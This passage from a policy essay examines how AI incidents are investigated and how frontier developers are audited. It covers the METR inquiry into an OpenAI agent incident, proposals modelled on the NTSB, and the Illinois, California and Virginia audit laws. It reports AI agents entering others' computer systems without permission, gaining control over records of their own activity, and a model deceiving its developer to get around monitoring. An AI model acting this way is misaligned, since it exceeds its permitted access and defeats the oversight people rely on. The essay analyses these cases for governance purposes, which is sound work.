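Some critics wanted an investigation that did not depend on OpenAI's permission. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a federal agency that could compel documents and testimony after AI incidents, as the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can after a plane crash.

| Decision | OpenAI incident | American air accident |
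|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders investigate | OpenAI invited them | The law gives the NTSB the job |
| Which questions they ask | OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven | The NTSB decides |
| What evidence they get | What OpenAI chose to share | The NTSB can issue subpoenas |
| What they publish | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The NTSB decides, within legal limits |

Airlines and manufacturers help the NTSB establish the facts, because they know their aircraft best, but the board writes its own conclusions. It can't release some evidence, such as cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes the parts of the transcripts that it considers relevant. The investigators at OpenAI had similar evidence in the agents' reasoning, but the company decided how much of it they could quote.

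Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call their investigation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was going on, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let its researchers answer questions during a busy period. Such cooperation is unusual and gave the public a much fuller account than OpenAI's report alone would have.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. METR itself had called for broader access than it received, and the July agreement left out three topics from its own list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose. The investigation is a good model for a quick first inquiry but a poor one for the full inquiry, which no independent party has yet carried out.

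Legal powers would have fixed the narrow scope, but they would not have let investigators obtain records that no longer existed. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected software in early July, it also wiped the agents' first message board. The second board's records date from 20 July, after the agents had gained enough control to alter them, although the investigators think it unlikely that the agents did so. Regulators require aircraft to carry flight recorders, and AI developers would need similar rules about what records to keep.

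Staff might also be less open with an official who can compel testimony than they were with invited researchers. Aviation reduces this problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about legal blame. An agency for AI incidents would probably need a similar separation, as well as enough computing power and expertise to analyse records on this scale.

### What OpenAI, METR and governments have said since

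OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation, more monitoring and clearer rules on who can stop a run. It said it would keep sharing what it learned, but did not commit to letting outsiders investigate the next incident. Its November agreements with METR and three other organisations may help outsiders notice a problem sooner, but these agreements still depend on the company's consent.

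Existing laws did not require an outside investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September, notes that California officials decided the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Goyal and colleagues explain that this duty covers narrowly defined events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation either.

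GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training or testing. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These proposals address the lost records and the penalty companies now face for openness.

In October the White House moved towards compulsory reporting after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Officials would learn from a report that something had happened,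 but they would still need someone to examine the company's evidence.

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September about new evidence that the agents' activity had been more extensive than OpenAI had disclosed, and about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Senator Josh Hawley announced plans for a Senate investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

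Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. METR's president testified about the incident and how to anticipate future ones, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

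The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the case goes ahead, the group could ask the court to make OpenAI hand over documents, including some that METR had no right to demand. Getting them would probably take far longer than METR's investigation, and they would have to be relevant to the legal claim.

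## Audit rules for frontier developers: Illinois, California and the White House accord

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has passed two laws on who may work as an AI auditor, and Virginia has ordered a study. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Illinois law will give auditors a legal right to evidence that METR had to negotiate for in its investigation at OpenAI, but the audits are routine checks and won't replace that kind of investigation.

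If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor still has a reason to please it. Regulators in other industries have dealt with this problem for decades, and their experience is useful for judging the new laws.

### Who picks the auditor and who reads the report

*Outsider Oversight* compares audits in finance, environmental protection, transport, health care and other fields. The systems differ widely, but all of them give auditors access to confidential information. Wherever a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an official body must first accredit that auditor. In 2022, AI audits generally had neither safeguard. According to the paper, if a company picks the auditor, pays the fee and sets the scope, and little is done after the audit, a "third-party" audit may work no differently from an internal one.

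A lot of evidence suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor affects the result. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that failed their car, so lenient stations gain business. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

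The evidence is mixed on whether forcing companies to change auditors regularly helps. An auditor who stays longer gets friendlier with the client but also learns more about how the company works. That knowledge matters for a complicated system, since it can take an outsider months just to understand how a large platform stores its advertising data.

*Outsider Oversight* makes several proposals:

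- A national incident reporting system would let anyone report harm from an algorithm, and auditors would start with the systems that attract repeated complaints. Complaints about American nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people in poor neighbourhoods tend to complain less, so the system would have to seek out their reports.
- An oversight board would set rules for auditors and punish those who broke them. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. A regulator or accreditation body could also choose the auditors, or pay them from a central fund.
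- Auditors would have guaranteed access to data and systems, if necessary through an intermediary. NIST already tests face recognition software through an interface that keeps the companies' models private.
- A public register would hold at least a summary of every audit.

The register does not have to publish everything at once. When the PCAOB finds certain faults in an accounting firm's work, it keeps them private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix them quickly, but clients don't learn about them in the meantime.

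### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on auditors' pay in the Indian state of Gujarat. Randomisation avoided a problem with most studies of auditors' pay, which compare auditors who may differ in other ways.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor to visit three times a year and measure their emissions. The system already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificate for a false report.

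The audit system still worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but visiting a textile plant and analysing the samples properly cost around 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often reported measurements they hadn't taken.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed under the old rules and 233 followed new ones:

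| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

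To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each reading with the second team's reading of the same pollutant at the same place:

error = (auditor's reading − second team's reading) ÷ standard deviation of the second team's readings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor reports 95 units of a pollutant, the second team finds 135, and the standard deviation is 80. The error is (95 − 135) ÷ 80, or −0.5, so the auditor made the factory look half a standard deviation cleaner than it was. The researchers averaged these errors over nine measures of air and water pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

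Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the standard 29% of the time. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The improvement held up when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two sets of rules, so the new rules had made the same auditors more honest and not merely attracted better ones.

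A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest factories improved the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't determine from the experiment which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. An auditor who earned a higher fee but faced no checks could take the money and still file a false report. If factories had kept the right to choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won work.

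### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but the basic incentive is the same for AI audits. Almost a third of Gujarat's audits were false despite certificates, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence. A law that relies only on weak safeguards like these may get similar results.

The checks are harder to copy. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a second team could repeat a reading within a couple of weeks. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how well a company controls the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon, so two competent, honest auditors might disagree about it.

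The Gujarat design would fit New York's hiring audits better. A second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios of a randomly chosen fifth of employers from the original records, and the city could pay more to auditors whose figures the second auditor confirmed.

Random assignment would also achieve less with so few companies and auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States. Only a handful of organisations have examined one from the inside. If only three auditors are qualified, a company will soon know all of them, even if they are assigned at random.

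A state could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditors itself, even if there were only five developers.

### Illinois: a yearly audit by law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit.

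The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this duty to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

Each company must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The audit does not cover discrimination by a hiring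 tool or an advertising system, however many people it affects.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and to delay release if the model scores above 50. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test and delayed any model that scored above 50. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 50 was a sensible limit.

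A company with undemanding rules could therefore get a good report. Platforms have a similar advantage under the Digital Services Act, because they write the risk assessments that their auditors review. Illinois does make it harder for companies to weaken their rules quietly, since they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which might reveal that nobody senior has the power to enforce the framework.

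### Choosing and paying the Illinois auditor

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so these are contracted audits. The act bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the act doesn't define. The rule clearly excludes an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but is less clear about one who also sells the developer advice or accepts free computing credits from it.

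An auditor with no such ties would still want its contract renewed. The act sets no limit on how long an auditor may stay with a company, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of the auditor's work. Illinois has adopted none of the main changes in the Gujarat experiment.

Legislators could fairly easily have the state collect audit fees from developers and pay the auditors itself. The act already makes each large developer pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law, and the state could collect audit fees the same way.

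### What the Illinois auditor can see and publish

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. To protect secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

These rights are stronger than those METR had at OpenAI, which could have ended the work after the first visit. But the act refers only to materials, so it is unclear whether an auditor can insist on interviewing staff or running a model. A company could also dispute what is reasonably necessary. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis which found that labour audits by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

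The auditor's report must describe the method, any material failures to comply and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain, as far as possible, what kind of information it removed and why.

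The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and if they ask to see the report, the company can still apply the permitted redactions. A regulator may therefore be unable to tell whether the company redacted a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and five years after that, which preserves it for a later court case.

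### Fines and missing reports

A company that skips the audit, withholds the report or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Under the Digital Services Act, a company of that size could pay up to 6% of its revenue, or $30 million. A developer with a very bad report might decide that the fine would cost less than publishing, as some New York employers seem to have done.

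It would be much harder to do so unnoticed. From 2027 every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can compare the few names on the list with the few reports, whereas researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for New York's audits.

The act also creates part of the incident reporting system that *Outsider Oversight* proposed. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and the public can report one too. But the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Someone wrongly denied a job or a benefit because of an algorithm couldn't use this system.

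### California: rules for auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and AB 1405 became law the same day. Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can qualify and when they can lose their status. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider auditors' technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Auditors may charge those companies market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

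The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know which tests are practical, but they would also help set standards for the people who may later examine their employers.

An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for systems well above the minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead leaves the work to an existing agency.

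AB 1405 goes further in one respect. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main rules for registered auditors:

- They can't audit systems or controls that they helped to build.
- They can't assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the auditee in the past 12 months.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit.
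- They must tell the auditee what they couldn't assess and what evidence they lacked.
- They must keep their records for at least ten years.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final law, an auditor can start discussing a job with the company within days of finishing a favourable report.

The registry also covers fewer audits than its name suggests. It applies only to audits of the internal controls needed to comply with state law. Researchers who test a public chatbot for bias probably don't need to register, and neither do most of the other auditors described in earlier sections. Someone who audits a San Francisco company only for compliance with the Illinois act might not need to either, because "state law" here seems to mean California law.

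Neither law gives auditors a right of access or requires a company to publish the results. A registered auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Members of the public can report misconduct, but they will struggle to spot it because they never see the audits.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
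| Who has duties | Large frontier developers | The state agency and auditors who seek approval | Anyone selling or conducting covered audits |
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No |
| Auditor's qualifications | Proven competence and experience with frontier safety experts | Criteria due by 2028 | Registration from 2029; the team must have the necessary skills |
| Independence | No financial interest either way; fee can't depend on the result | Criteria must address conflicts; fee can't depend on the result | No auditing one's own work; limits on moving between jobs |
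| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No right | No right |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Auditors report yearly to the state on their methods and funding | Registration details only |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of approved status | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |

The first Illinois audits may take place before California has approved any organisation, and up to a year before its registry opens. Illinois developers will therefore have to judge auditors' competence themselves, although they have the least reason to choose a demanding auditor.

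### Virginia's study and the White House accord

Virginia's law is the weakest of the state measures because it imposes no duty on developers or auditors. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), also known as HB 797, directs a legislative commission to evaluate the feasibility and effects of a framework for verification organisations.

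The original bill would have created a state licence for independent verification organisations, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Instead, the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, provided $25,000 for the study. The law only requires an evaluation, so the commission could conclude that Virginia shouldn't license anyone, although the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised legislators in several states, has described the law as an instruction to recommend licensing.

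The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, so developers can legally stay out of it. It can start sooner than the Illinois audits, but it is likely to be weakest with the developers that most need checking, because they have the most reason to refuse.

The Illinois act lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state accepts it as equivalent. The federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so a purely voluntary accord seems unlikely to qualify.

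### How much assurance an audit gives

Auditors under the Illinois act assess whether a company has "substantially complied", but they could base that judgment on a week of reading documents or on months of testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, who stand to benefit from demand for such work.

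At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and reaches conclusions mostly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

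AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet possible. At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the audit's conclusion.

Suppose a company says that only ten employees can copy its most capable model. In a basic audit, the auditor might read the security policy and ask the head of security whether people follow it. With deeper access, the auditor could check the access logs and interview engineers separately. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the logs were genuine and that the company had no second copy of the model on servers it hadn't mentioned.

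A published level would help readers compare audits. Two developers could both receive favourable reports in Illinois even if one auditor had tested the safeguards and the other had only read about them. The act requires each report to describe its method, so an expert could work out the difference, but most readers would see only that both companies had passed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. An audit in March may reveal little about a model released in June. The paper proposes combining regular deep audits with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. Of these checks, Illinois requires only a yearly audit.

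### Too few auditors

A law can require audits before enough people have learned to do them. Many of those who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and conflict-of-interest rules exclude some of the rest. If only two or three organisations are qualified, a developer can't easily replace one that drops out, and the auditor may have trouble staying independent of such an important client.

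The Institute for Security and Technology discussed this problem in its comments on a different proposal, to have private assessors examine frontier developers. The institute argued that the United States would have to build a private assessment industry from scratch, and that government assessors could be faster and more independent with only about five laboratories to examine.

Government assessors wouldn't need to win next year's contract, which would remove the main conflict of interest, but they would still need enough skilled staff. The proposal would require a federal agency to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if the agency missed its deadline, so a short-staffed agency would provide little protection.

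*Frontier AI Auditing* favours a private market with both commercial and non-profit auditors, as might be expected given its contributors. It suggests that small specialists work together when none has all the necessary skills. It also calls for an accreditation programme and a body like the PCAOB to supervise the auditors.

Strict entry rules could make the shortage worse. *Outsider Oversight* found strong support for training, common standards and accreditation. It found mixed evidence that government licences improve quality, and substantial evidence that they reduce the supply of services. It therefore favours accreditation by a professional body, and argues that public interest groups, law firms and journalists should be eligible as well as academics.

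California has made it easier for accountants to enter AI auditing by letting them satisfy many of AB 1405's requirements through their own profession's standards. That could bring in large firms quickly, as happened with the European platform audits. Accountants are used to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but they would have to hire people who can judge the quality of language model tests.

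### Auditing without agreed tests

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that might face audits, opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a registry would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust.

The Chamber is right about the lack of standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has settled what these are for frontier AI. Inspectors often disagree even in older fields such as food safety. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code.

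That example also supports the other side, because a randomised trial found that training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent. They could hardly have improved if the authorities had banned inspections until everyone agreed. SB 813 partly answers the Chamber's complaint by requiring the state to look for existing standards and revise its criteria as methods improve.

Much of an Illinois audit can be done with existing methods. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported incidents on time and published a summary that matches its internal results. Where methods are still immature, limiting what an audit claims makes more sense than having no audit.

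More detailed standards would make audits easier to compare, but they can also encourage auditors to just work through a checklist. *Outsider Oversight* recommends narrow questions instead. "Does this advertising system violate the Fair Housing Act?" gives an auditor much clearer guidance than "Is it biased?"

### Audits as a seal of approval

A company can advertise a narrow audit as proof that its whole product is acceptable. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, claimed 100% accuracy for every demographic group under what it called the ACLU's method. *Outsider Oversight* points out that accuracy was irrelevant to the legal dispute over how the company had collected people's faces.

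The danger grows if an audit also protects the company in court. Under an early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified a developer's model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

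Legislators removed that protection. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it, so a developer can still show a court that it hired an auditor. California must also state publicly that approving or registering an auditor doesn't mean it endorses anyone.

Such disclaimers may have little effect, since few customers will read a notice on a government website. AB 1405 more usefully requires auditors to list what they couldn't examine, but that list goes to the auditee, which doesn't have to publish it. In Illinois the public will at least see a redacted report and can compare it with the company's advertising.

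The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that auditors will protect their reputations because a single case of fraud can destroy them. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal. But Andersen had a reputation to protect when it approved Enron's accounts, and the threat of losing it didn't prevent the fraud.

### The cost of audits

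Nobody yet knows what an Illinois audit will cost. American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules that Congress passed after Enron, according to a study cited in *Outsider Oversight*. If an AI audit cost as much, it would equal 0.44% of the smallest covered developer's revenue and a far smaller share of a large developer's. Cost is a more serious objection to requiring audits of start-ups, which Illinois does not do.

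The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law covers running costs with registration fees, which auditors will probably pass on to their clients. High fees could also keep out small non-profits.

A low price can be a sign of poor work. In Gujarat, audits were cheap partly because auditors skipped the measurements, and factories had no reason to pay for better audits. A developer in Illinois will be able to choose the lowest of several offers, as long as the auditor meets the act's requirements. The act doesn't set a minimum fee or number of hours, so the state would have to judge from the redacted report whether the auditor had done enough work.
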